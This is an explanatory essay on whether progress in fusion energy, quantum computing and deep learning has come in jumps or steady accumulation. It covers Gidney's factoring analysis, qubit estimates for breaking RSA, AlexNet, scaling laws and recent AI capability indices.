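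Helion, a company in Washington State, made a bolder promise in 2023, when it agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from a fusion plant starting in 2028. Its machine fires two rings of plasma at each other, squeezes them with magnets, and draws electricity directly from the magnetic field as the plasma pushes back. Recovering electricity this way could greatly reduce the gain it needs. If the machine delivered 90% of its electricity to the plasma and recovered 90% of the energy that came out, it would break even on electricity at a Q of about 0.23.

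There are good reasons to doubt the 2028 date. Helion expected its previous machine, Polaris, to produce net electricity in 2024, but it did not. The company wants to use deuterium and helium-3, which release less of their energy as neutrons but are much harder to burn than deuterium and tritium. Wurzel and Hsu's update added results that nine experiments had published in scientific journals since 2022. Helion's machines were not among them, so outsiders have had little to check.

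Pacific Fusion, which compresses its fuel with pulses of electric current, started building a research campus in New Mexico in August 2026, according to the American nuclear weapons agency (NNSA, 2026). The company says its system will have 100 times the overall gain of the National Ignition Facility at a tenth of the cost. If the baseline is that facility's 2022 shot, the system would release about as much fusion energy as it draws in electricity.

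Most sceptics now worry more about engineering than about reaching breakeven. Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* asked several experts in May 2026 for the biggest remaining obstacle. Arianna Gleason of the SLAC laboratory chose materials, because the parts around the plasma must survive intense heat and radiation for years. Gleason also said that a laser plant would need about ten shots a second, while the National Ignition Facility manages one to three a day. The rate would have to rise at least 288,000-fold, and each shot needs a nearly perfect new target.

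Commonwealth is designing its power plant so that workers can regularly replace the vessel around the plasma as it becomes damaged. This could work, but each replacement would add to the plant's costs through lost output and more radioactive waste. Other companies hope to avoid some of the difficulty with simpler machines. Zap Energy's design, for example, uses no large magnets, but the company first has to control a notoriously unstable kind of plasma.

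Fuel is another problem. A plant producing 1,000 megawatts of fusion power would burn about 56 kilograms of tritium a year, more than most estimates of the world's civilian stock. The plant would have to make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons hit it. Each reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases only one neutron, and some neutrons escape or hit something else. Designers therefore add materials such as beryllium or lead, which give off two neutrons when a fast one strikes them. Commonwealth plans to use a molten salt containing lithium and beryllium, which would also carry away the heat. No one has run such a system at the scale of a power plant, and SPARC will not test one.

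## Was quantum computing stuck, or was its progress hard to see?

The record for fusion gain in a tokamak has stood since 1997. Quantum computing's best-known record, for factoring, looks even worse. A quantum computer factored 15 in 2001 and, by a strict count, none had factored 21 by 2025.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that factors large numbers efficiently. This alarmed cryptographers because RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, is secure only while nobody can factor the product of two large primes. Many physicists doubted that anyone could control qubits precisely enough to run the algorithm. *Surface code quantum error correction incorporating accurate error propagation* (2010) credits the invention of quantum error correction in 1995 and the proof of the threshold theorem in 1996 with easing that doubt. The theorem showed that a quantum calculation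 can be any length if every component's error rate is below a fixed threshold. By the end of 1996 theorists knew that a code-breaking quantum computer was possible in principle, but nearly thirty years later nobody had built one.

### Why 21 is so much harder to factor than 15

Gidney (2025), in *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?*, explains why the factoring record has moved so little. Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, compares the multiplications that Shor's algorithm needs for the two numbers. At each step the computer multiplies a running total by a fixed number and keeps the remainder after dividing by the number it is factoring. If the first multiplier is 2, each later one is the square of the one before, again reduced to a remainder:

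- To factor 15: 2, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1
- To factor 21: 2, 4, 16, 4, 16, 4, 16, 4, 16, 4

Multiplying by 1 takes no gates, so six of the eight steps for 15 need none. The first step takes almost no gates for either number because the total always starts at 1. For 15, that leaves a single multiplication by 4, which is very easy because 15 is one less than a power of two. The computer only has to rotate the binary digits. For example, 7 is 0111 in binary, and 4 × 7 leaves a remainder of 13, which is 1101. No such trick works for 21, and nine of its ten multiplications take many gates.

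The circuit that factored 15 used 21 entangling gates, the two-qubit operations that cause most errors. Gidney's circuit for 21 needs 2,405. If each of these gates fails 1% of the time, the circuit for 15 runs without an error in 81% of attempts and the circuit for 21 in about one attempt in 30 billion. Halving the error rate raises the odds for 21 to only about one in 170,000. At an error rate of 0.1%, they reach 9%, ignoring errors in idle qubits. Engineers could therefore make their gates several times better without changing the factoring record.

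Extrapolating from the numbers factored so far gives silly answers. *Extrapolating quantum factoring* (2025) takes 15 and 21 as two points about ten years apart, a gain of half a binary digit per decade. At that rate, quantum computers would threaten RSA in about 20,000 years. Even the second point is doubtful. Some papers claim to have factored 21, but Gidney rejects the ones he knows of because their designers simplified the circuits using information equivalent to knowing the factors.

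Sceptics are unimpressed by this defence. Hackaday's *Why Haven’t Quantum Computers Factored 21 Yet?* (2026) uses Gidney's figures to argue that the machines are nowhere near as advanced as the marketing suggests. The complaint is fair, because anyone can check a factorisation by hand but has to trust a laboratory's measurement of its own error rates. Researchers who ask the public to ignore the simplest test should offer another one that their machines could fail. Gidney suggests watching whether error-correcting codes become more reliable as they get larger, a test that quantum computers failed for a long time.

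### Better gates and the Willow chip

In the 1990s the required error rates were far out of reach, but the surface code raised the threshold to around 1%, which was within range of real machines. In 2014 researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, reported superconducting two-qubit gates with an error rate of about 0.6%. In 2025 the company IonQ reported 0.01% for gates between trapped ions, which are charged atoms held in place by electric fields. Specialists usually quote these results as fidelities, 99.4% and 99.99%, which makes a sixtyfold improvement look small.

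Google's *Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit* (2022) reported the first experiment in which a larger quantum error-correcting code began to outperform a smaller one. The distance-5 surface code had an error rate of 2.914% per correction cycle, only slightly below the 3.028% of the distance-3 code.

The company's next chip, Willow, did much better in results published in December 2024. Willow has 105 qubits, and the main experiment used 101 of them to store one distance-7 logical qubit. Of these, 49 held the data, 48 checked neighbouring data qubits for errors, and four helped to return stray qubits to their proper states. According to *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, the logical error rate fell by a factor of 2.14 each time the distance rose by two, reaching 0.143% per cycle at distance 7.

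In 2022 that factor, known as the suppression factor, was only 1.04. Twelve further increases in distance would cut errors about 9,000-fold with a factor of 2.14, but only 1.6-fold with a factor of 1.04. As the threshold formula implies, a moderate improvement in the qubits was enough to make a nearly useless code promising.

Willow's logical qubit also lasted 2.4 times as long as its best physical qubit. On a smaller code, an ordinary computer worked out the errors as the experiment ran and kept up for as many as a million cycles. But the experiment tested memory, so Willow stored a single logical qubit without using it to calculate anything.

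### IBM's sampling experiment

In July 2026 IBM and the University of Chicago announced a calculation on 70 logical qubits that they said was beyond the practical reach of ordinary computers. The task was sampling, in which the machine runs a complicated circuit many times and records the outputs. The outputs have no practical use, but it should be very hard to produce outputs with the same statistics on an ordinary computer. IBM (2026) put the quantum running time at about 15 minutes, and its research director said, "We are now firmly in the quantum advantage era."

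By August, Manabe, Gu and Pan had simulated the circuit on ordinary hardware (*Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, 2026). The simulation took about 159 hours of processing time on Nvidia H100 chips, which a modest cluster could finish in an afternoon. Their method exploited IBM's arrangement of the qubits in a line with open ends. IBM's team then joined the ends into a ring, ran a new circuit on 64 qubits, and added Manabe, Gu and Pan to its paper as co-authors. Their simulation method appears to be impractical for the new circuit.

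The more lasting contribution may be a way to check such a calculation. In *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) started with a type of circuit that ordinary computers can simulate, so they could measure how close its output was to the right answer. This fidelity was 0.38, where 1 is perfect. They then inserted 314 T gates, which make a circuit hard to simulate, in places where the gates would not disturb the error checks. IBM's machine performs these gates by adjusting later control signals, so they add no noise. The researchers calculated that the fidelity after this change was at least 0.349.

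However, IBM's method detects errors without correcting them. The researchers discarded every run in which any of the 12 checking qubits signalled an error, keeping only about one in 2,600. If a circuit with twice as many gates also had twice as many chances to fail, they would keep about one run in 7 million. Collecting the same number of results would then take at least 26 days instead of a quarter of an hour. Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, error detection cannot scale indefinitely.

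### Magic states and Quantinuum's record

Google's main result of 2026 concerned a different weakness. The surface code makes some gates easy to protect, but not all the gates a general-purpose computer needs. The usual solution is to prepare a "magic state", a qubit in a special state that the computer uses up to perform one of the difficult gates. Breaking RSA would take billions of magic states.

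*Google's Quantum Computer Just Achieved a Major Breakthrough With 'Magic States'* (Starr, 2026) describes how Google's team "cultivated" these states on Willow by growing each one in a small code, checking it along the way and throwing it out if anything went wrong. This cut errors about fortyfold, to 0.01% or less. In the strictest runs, only about 8% of attempts survived. These losses matter much less than IBM's, because a computer can replace a failed magic state without restarting the whole calculation. Moving a finished state into a larger code was a bigger drawback, because it introduced new errors.

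In November, *'A new record in quantum error correction'* (Hughes, 2026) reported a record-low failure rate of 0.0005% on Helios, Quantinuum's machine with 98 trapped ions. Quantum Computing Report gives 0.0046% per logical qubit per cycle for a memory test of Quantinuum's Helix code, so the two figures may describe different measurements. Even the higher figure is about a thirtieth of Willow's error rate. Helix also needs fewer qubits, since it stores two logical qubits in 20 physical ones, not counting those used to check for errors.

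The Helix test lasted only 20 rounds, and trapped ions work much more slowly than superconducting circuits. The two machines are also hard to compare because they use different codes. Quantinuum's *Real Time Error Correction at Increased Scale* points out that every code has its own threshold, so an experiment can show that a machine is below the threshold only for a particular code.

### How many qubits would it take to break RSA?

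While engineers improved the hardware, theorists lowered their estimates of how much would be needed. The standard target is RSA-2048, which uses a 2,048-bit number (617 decimal digits). Multiplying the number of qubits by the running time in days gives a rough measure of the total work.

| Date of estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Million qubit-days | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
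| 2012 | 1 billion | 1.1 days | 1,100 | Grid with links between neighbours |
| 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 5.9 | Almost the same |
| May 2025 | under 1 million | under a week | about 5 | Same as 2019 |
| February 2026 | under 100,000 | about a month | about 3 | Adds links between distant qubits |
| March 2026 | about 11,000 | about 120 years | about 480 | Slow, movable atoms |
| March 2026 | about 102,000 | 97 days | about 10 | Movable atoms, many gates at once |

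The estimates from 2012 to 2025 are the easiest to compare because all three assume a flat grid of qubits, gate errors of 0.1% and a cycle of error correction every microsecond. The figure of a billion comes from *Surface codes*. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) cut the total work nearly 200-fold, partly by using small lookup tables to combine several multiplications into one. It assumed a machine no better than the one in 2012, and if anything slightly worse, because it allowed more time for the control system to react.

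Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, reduced the number of qubits needed another twentyfold but made the running time longer, so the total work barely changed. This is still an improvement, because a machine with a million qubits should be much easier to build than one with 20 million.

Much of the saving came from a method that Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher published in 2024. The computer works with a huge number's remainders after division by many small primes, instead of storing the number itself. For instance, 99 is the only number below 221 that leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 13 and 14 when divided by 17. The computer can deal with one prime at a time, reusing the same few qubits. Gidney combined this with denser storage for idle qubits and with magic state cultivation, which nobody had yet tested on a real machine. His design needs about 1,400 logical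 qubits, compared with about 6,200 in 2019.

Gidney could see no way to save another factor of ten without changing the assumptions about the hardware. Nine months later, Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026), in *The Pinnacle Architecture*, achieved that saving by changing one of those assumptions. They kept the same error rate and speed but let qubits interact with others further away. This allows the use of qLDPC codes, which pack many logical qubits into one block. The extra connections are hard to build on superconducting chips because their qubits cannot move.

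Lasers can hold neutral atoms and move them around. In March 2026, researchers at Caltech and the start-up Oratomic used this to lower the estimate to around 10,000 qubits. But the smallest version would take 120 years to break RSA-2048, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* also describes a version that would take 97 days, which needs about 102,000 qubits and relies on less developed methods for running many gates at once. Both versions assume one cycle of error correction per millisecond, which is a thousand times slower than in Gidney's design but several times faster than in a recent experiment with atoms.

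Two estimates from late 2026 show why the assumptions matter more than the number of qubits. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 22,593 qubits could complete the calculation in 3.14 days. Cat qubits are superconducting circuits that strongly resist one of the two main types of error, in which a 0 turns into a 1 or the reverse. The estimate requires each qubit to go about 100 years without such an error, far longer than anyone has measured. An extra layer of error correction would reduce that requirement to about an hour but double the number of qubits. By contrast, *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (Sharma and Lau, 2026) keeps Gidney's hardware model and million-qubit limit but cuts the running time to 2.7 days.

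Quantum computers may break elliptic-curve cryptography before RSA, because elliptic-curve keys are shorter and so easier to break. Many websites and most cryptocurrencies use elliptic-curve cryptography. According to Physics World, Google's researchers estimated that 500,000 superconducting qubits could break a common version in 18 minutes. They withheld the circuit and published a cryptographic proof that it works. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush and colleagues (2026) thank an outside researcher for finding a software bug that would have let someone fake an earlier version of the proof.

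### The remaining gap

The most advanced quantum processors have a few hundred qubits at most. Physicists have held 6,100 neutral atoms in a single array but have not yet computed with it. Even a million qubits of Willow's quality would not be enough for Gidney's design, which uses 1,352 physical qubits for each active logical qubit and needs a logical error rate of about 10^−15 per cycle. At Willow's suppression factor of 2.14, reaching that rate would take about 13,000 physical qubits per logical qubit, even without the rare bursts of errors that Google found. The design also needs cultivated magic states with an error rate of about 10^−7, but Google has demonstrated only 10^−4.

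So the field was making progress. Gates improved steadily, and between 2012 and 2025 better algorithms and codes cut the estimated number of qubits needed by a factor of a thousand. Outsiders saw little of this because none of it let anyone do anything new. The sceptics still have a point about usefulness, since neither a sampling test nor a logical memory does a job that a customer would pay for.

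### Quantum hype

Many of the field's announcements reached the public, but they were often poor guides to its progress. In October 2019 Google claimed "quantum supremacy" after its 53-qubit Sycamore chip took 200 seconds to complete a sampling task that Google estimated would take the best supercomputer 10,000 years. IBM replied within days that the supercomputer could do it in two and a half days if it made full use of its disk storage. Two years later, Chinese researchers did an equivalent task in about 15 hours on 512 graphics processors.

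Sycamore was still an impressive machine. But claims that a quantum computer has beaten ordinary computers rest on a comparison with the best ordinary method known so far, so a better method can overturn them. IBM's claim in 2026 ran into the same problem. In 2024, Google announced that Willow had taken five minutes to do a sampling task that would take a supercomputer 10^25 years. Willow's error suppression factor of 2.14 was the more important result, but the sampling figure was easier to put in a headline.

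Microsoft's announcements raised a more basic doubt about whether its qubits exist. The company has spent two decades trying to build qubits from Majorana modes, states of electrons that should resist errors naturally. In 2018 a team it funded at Delft reported strong evidence for these states in *Nature*, then retracted the paper in 2021 after other physicists found problems with how the team had selected its data. In February 2025 Microsoft unveiled a chip called Majorana 1 and promised useful quantum computers in "years, not decades". *Nature* published an accompanying paper, but its editors added a note that the results were not evidence of Majorana modes in the device. Microsoft says it has more data, but many physicists remain unconvinced.

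Investors had even less information with which to judge progress. Shares in small quantum companies rose several-fold in late 2024, helped by the news about Willow. On 7 January 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that 15 years would be early for very useful quantum computers, 30 would be late, and many people would believe an estimate of 20. The next day IonQ's shares fell about 39% and Rigetti's about 45%, although no laboratory had reported a setback. By June Huang was saying that quantum computing had reached an inflection point.

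The term "logical qubit" has also caused confusion, because it covers both qubits that only detect errors and qubits that correct them. *Quantinuum Squeezes 94 Logical Qubits from 98 Physical* (2026) describes an experiment on Helios in which the code needed only two extra qubits to detect errors. When the team also corrected errors, the same machine provided 48 logical qubits. IBM's 70 logical qubits only detected errors. Qubits that only detect errors are useful for short experiments, but a calculation with billions of steps would almost never finish without an error, so its operators would have to discard nearly every attempt.

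### What the experts expect

Gil Kalai, a mathematician and one of the field's most persistent critics, argues that noise will prevent large-scale error correction from ever working. Willow's results are strong evidence against this, especially now that experiments with trapped ions and neutral atoms have also gone below the threshold for their codes. But a new kind of error could still appear in much larger machines.

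Experts disagree about the engineering. Quanta Magazine's *New Advances Bring the Era of Quantum Computers Closer Than Ever* reports that some physicists now suspect powerful machines are years rather than decades away. Dolev Bluvstein, who runs Oratomic, told the magazine, "We're going to actually do this." Jeff Thompson of Princeton, who runs a rival company, thought Oratomic's assumptions about speed were aggressive. Mark Saffman of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who also works for a competitor, first wanted to see 100 or 1,000 atoms get through about a million rounds of error correction. His request is reasonable, since a 97-day calculation at one round per millisecond would need more than 8 billion rounds.

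Organizations can start replacing vulnerable encryption without agreeing on when a quantum computer will be able to break it. Google plans to stop relying on RSA and elliptic curves by 2029, and the American government by 2035. Gidney supports phasing out the old schemes after 2030 because he would rather not have security depend on slow progress, not because he expects a large enough machine by then. Google's researchers also warn against expecting processors to grow gradually and predictably, because progress depends on overcoming particular barriers to scaling. If they are right, the number of qubits could stay low for years and then rise quickly.

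Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, has criticised exaggerated claims about quantum computing for much of his career. In November 2025 he wrote that recent progress in hardware had made it a "live possibility" that a fault-tolerant quantum computer would run Shor's algorithm before the American presidential election of 2028. Factoring 15 would count if the computer used error-corrected qubits, even though a quantum computer had already factored 15 in 2001. He was not predicting that anyone would break RSA before the election.

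## Was deep learning a breakthrough or an accumulation?

Researchers worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning decades before they had the hardware to use them on a large scale, much as theorists did with quantum error correction. In 2012, a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and many writers date the start of deep learning to that victory.

### Fifty years of ingredients

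The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1958. Like a unit in a modern network, it added up weighted inputs, but its output was simply 1 if the total passed a cut-off and 0 if it did not. After each training example, a simple rule adjusted the weights:

new weight = old weight + (correct output − actual output) × input

The perceptron had only one layer of adjustable weights, so it could not do some easy tasks, such as outputting 1 only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Either input alone has to push the total past the cut-off, so both together push it further past, and the perceptron wrongly outputs 1. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed such limits in a 1969 book. Adding a layer solves the problem, but at the time nobody had a good way to train a network with several layers.

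Backpropagation later provided an efficient way to calculate how each weight in a network affects its error. Testing a million weights one at a time would take a million runs of the network. Backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers, covering every weight in a single pass. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the underlying method in 1970, but it caught on for neural networks only after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams demonstrated it in 1986.

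The convolutional network goes back to a design Kunihiko Fukushima published in 1980. The network slides a small grid of weights across an image to detect the same edge or corner wherever it appears. A five-by-five grid needs only 25 weights, however large the image. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a convolutional network to read handwritten postcodes, and banks later used its successors to read cheques.

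Two more ingredients arrived in the 2000s. Graphics processors, which chipmakers had developed for video games, can do many simple multiplications at once, and neural networks consist mostly of such multiplications. In 2009 Stanford researchers used graphics processors to train some networks up to 70 times faster than on an ordinary processor. That year Fei-Fei Li and colleagues also released ImageNet, a collection of photographs that they had paid online workers to label.

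Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton put these ingredients together in AlexNet. They trained it on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs for about six days, using two gaming processors. The network had about 60 million weights, compared with 60,000 in LeCun's best-known network, from 1998. Its basic design was more than twenty years old, but they added useful tricks, such as randomly switching off units during training so that the network would not rely too heavily on any one of them.

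*AI Generations* (2025) calls the 1950s to the 2010s an age of algorithmic innovation, in which data and computing power were secondary. This describes the perceptron's problem well, since solving it took a new idea. It fits the years from 1989 to 2012 less well, because the biggest differences between LeCun's networks and AlexNet were in size, data and speed.

### How far ahead was AlexNet?

For each photograph in the ImageNet contest, a program guessed five of 1,000 possible categories. Its answer counted as an error if none of the five was right.

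| Year | Lowest error rate |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 6.7% |

A version of AlexNet trained on extra images did slightly better, with an error rate of 15.3%. The 2012 runner-up's error rate was 26.2%, worse than the previous year's winner, so anyone working on the older methods had good reason to see AlexNet as a breakthrough.

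AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet was only three to six years ahead of the previous trend. The best error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011, then by 9.4 points in 2012 with AlexNet. At the earlier pace, a 9.4-point drop would have taken about four years, so AlexNet came three years early. But cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% is much harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%, so AI Impacts also tried scales that account for this. AlexNet was four years early on a logarithmic scale and six years early when progress was measured as one divided by the error rate.

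All three figures depend on a "trend" from two contests, so they are little more than guesses. The results after 2012 are more informative. The error rate fell by about 9% from 2010 to 2011, by 36% in AlexNet's year, and by an average of 36% a year over the next two years. So AlexNet looks more like the first year of a faster trend than an isolated jump. The better of two people who took the same test had an error rate of 5.1%, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, and programs did better than that in 2015.

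The faster trend came from a change in what researchers worked on. An online textbook chapter, kube-dojo's *The ImageNet Smash*, reports that the vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks in 2013, and almost all did in 2014. Specialists had some warning, because in 2011 a Swiss team had used graphics processors to train a convolutional network that beat human volunteers at recognising German traffic signs.

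### The smoother record of computer chess

Chess provides a much longer record. Players and programs have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference in strength:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−rating lead ÷ 400))

Suppose a chess program starts 200 Elo points below the world champion and gains 50 a year. Its expected score against the champion is 24% at first, 50% after four years and 76% after eight. Its rating rises steadily, but the public will probably remember only the year the champion loses. In chess, that year was 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

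AI Impacts based its finding of no discontinuity in chess on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list of the best programs from 1984 to 2018. The list covers programs for ordinary computers, so it leaves out special-purpose machines such as Deep Blue. It also ends before 2020, when the leading program, Stockfish, added a neural network.

A 2013 review by Grace, cited in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), found that better algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much improvement as better hardware in chess, Go and several kinds of mathematical problem. The algorithmic gains came mostly in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve over the years. Grace considered the 50% to 100% estimate optimistic, because people are more likely to measure progress in fields where it is fast.

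### Scaling laws

Language models have an even smoother record. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded its rival Anthropic, described how the loss of a language model falls as developers use more computing power. A common form of this scaling law is

loss = irreducible loss + A × (computing power)^(−α)

No model can remove the irreducible loss, because text is never fully predictable. A sets the size of the remaining loss, and α sets how fast it shrinks. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured α at 0.093 and took the irreducible loss to be 1.9, using natural logarithms. Suppose a model starts with a loss of 3.9.

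| Computing power | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct next fragment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 3.51 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 3.20 | 4.1% |
| 1,000 | 2.95 | 5.2% |
| 10,000 | 2.75 | 6.4% |

Each tenfold increase in computing power removes 19% of the reducible loss, so halving that loss takes about 1,700 times as much computing power. The computing power used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and at that rate a 1,700-fold increase takes a little over five years.

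The law does not predict which abilities a model will gain, and some emerge suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. The exponent also varies with the training text and with how developers split it into fragments. In a 2022 study, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found an exponent of 0.154, which means that halving the reducible loss takes only 90 times as much computing power.

### Computing power and better algorithms

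Developers can also lower the loss with better methods. Hernandez and Brown found that training a network to AlexNet's level took 44 times less computing power in 2019 than in 2012, so the requirement halved about every 15 months.

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of published language models. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Ho's team estimated that algorithmic progress cut the computing power needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, while the computing power used for training grew roughly ten-million-fold. Measured in doublings, about 62% of the progress came from computing power and 38% from algorithms.

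The algorithmic share is uncertain because Ho and colleagues did not measure it directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this kind of estimate to how economists measure productivity, as the growth left over after accounting for known inputs. Any error in the estimated effect of computing power therefore also distorts the estimate for algorithms. Models with better algorithms also tended to be larger, which makes the two effects hard to separate. One critic, Whitfill, argued in 2025 that correcting for this could reduce the 22,000 figure about tenfold.

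### One large idea or many small ones?

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They removed one improvement at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much more computing power it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half of the computing power. Their effects also overlapped, so the combined gain over an older type of network was 7.9-fold, compared with 21.7-fold if the separate gains are multiplied together.

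That older type was the LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and carries a kind of summary forward. In 2017 eight researchers at Google published the transformer, which lets every word draw directly on all the earlier ones through attention. During training, the transformer can process all the words of a passage at once, which suits graphics processors. Translation researchers had already added attention to older networks in 2014, and the Google team kept the attention and removed the rest of the older network.

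Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves gives the transformer a 77-fold advantage at the scale of 2017 and a 352-fold advantage at the scale of 2023.

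| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of gain, counting doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Other changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

Kaplan's team had advised developers to use most of their extra computing power for larger models, a mistake that arose partly because its experiments were too small. DeepMind corrected it in 2022 by showing that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion.

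Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress is "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest". Their result is the best evidence that deep learning depended on a breakthrough, but it extrapolates from models with at most 29 million weights to training runs hundreds of thousands of times larger. They also could not explain a factor of 6.5 in Ho and colleagues' estimate. If many small improvements accounted for all of that factor, the transformer's share would still be 59%, down from 72%.

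Progress since the transformer looks more like accumulation. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined the best public model designs and the best public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. It found that better data had cut the computing power needed for a given test score 12-fold, and better designs only 3.7-fold. The early collection contained pages that Reddit users had linked to. Later ones drew on the whole web, with trained filters picking out useful text.

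These experiments were also small, and Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may help large models less. They suggest that newer designs helped mainly by stopping very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit their method cannot measure. Their findings do not really contradict those of Gundlach and colleagues, because the transformer was already standard by 2019.

The transformer's growing advantage makes it hard to call deep learning either a breakthrough or an accumulation. The transformer dates from 2017, but it kept adding to algorithmic progress for years, even without new ideas, because developers kept buying more computing power. The measured pace of progress also depends on which architecture is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger modern transformers would seem to gain 63% a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs, but nothing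 compared with ordinary transformers.

### Faster progress since 2024

A single new result is not enough to tell whether a measure has jumped once or started to rise faster. If the measure had been rising by 14 points a year, a one-off jump of 5 points would leave it 5 points above the old trend from then on. If its growth rate doubled instead, it would be 14 points above the old trend after one year and 28 after two.

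The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from dozens of tests into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on it, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on this index and three other measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted the results of later models.

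On three of the four measures, two straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Scores jumped once when reasoning models arrived, then grew two to three times as fast as before. On the index itself, Epoch AI puts the trend at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

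The acceleration may not apply to every kind of work. The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The date of the change is also uncertain, since another analysis by Epoch AI places it in April 2024.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a different measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete 50% of the time. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the time horizon used to double about every seven months but has doubled about every 3.5 months since 2024.

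### From 169 to 174

*The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter, reported on 11 November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the index. The previous record was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, the gain of 5 points represents

5 ÷ 14 = 0.36 years, or about 4.3 months

The time between the two models' releases has to be subtracted from this figure. Epoch AI's *Models* page lists an OpenAI model from 3 September 2026 as the previous leader. If that was GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.2 followed 2.2 months later, on 9 November, so the jump was about two months. The page lists the OpenAI model's score as 166, not 169, which would make the jump nearly five months. Both figures are far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. The gap between the two models' scores is also about as wide as the uncertainty in a single score. For example, the 90% interval for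 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro runs from 142.6 to 147.3.

Some individual tests seem to show far more dramatic progress. Humanity's Last Exam consists of very hard questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues introduced the exam in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2 in its launch announcement. Fable 5.2 could use tools, which explains part of the difference. Tests like this also exaggerate changes in pace, because scores move slowly near 0% and 100% and quickly in between.

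The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring usefulness. It measures how often AI systems' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. The best system scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Anthropic's announcement gives scores of about 21% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

Measured by the odds of success, the last step was smaller than it looks. The odds rose about tenfold between October 2025 and GPT-6 Astra, and another 2.6-fold with Fable 5.2. If GPT-6 Astra dates from early September, the 2.6-fold gain took about two months, compared with about four at the earlier pace. This rough calculation gives the same small jump as the Epoch index, but neither test has a long enough record to show whether growth has become faster.

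### Is Anthropic moving twice as fast?

In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic. The assessment drew on interviews and internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

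Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

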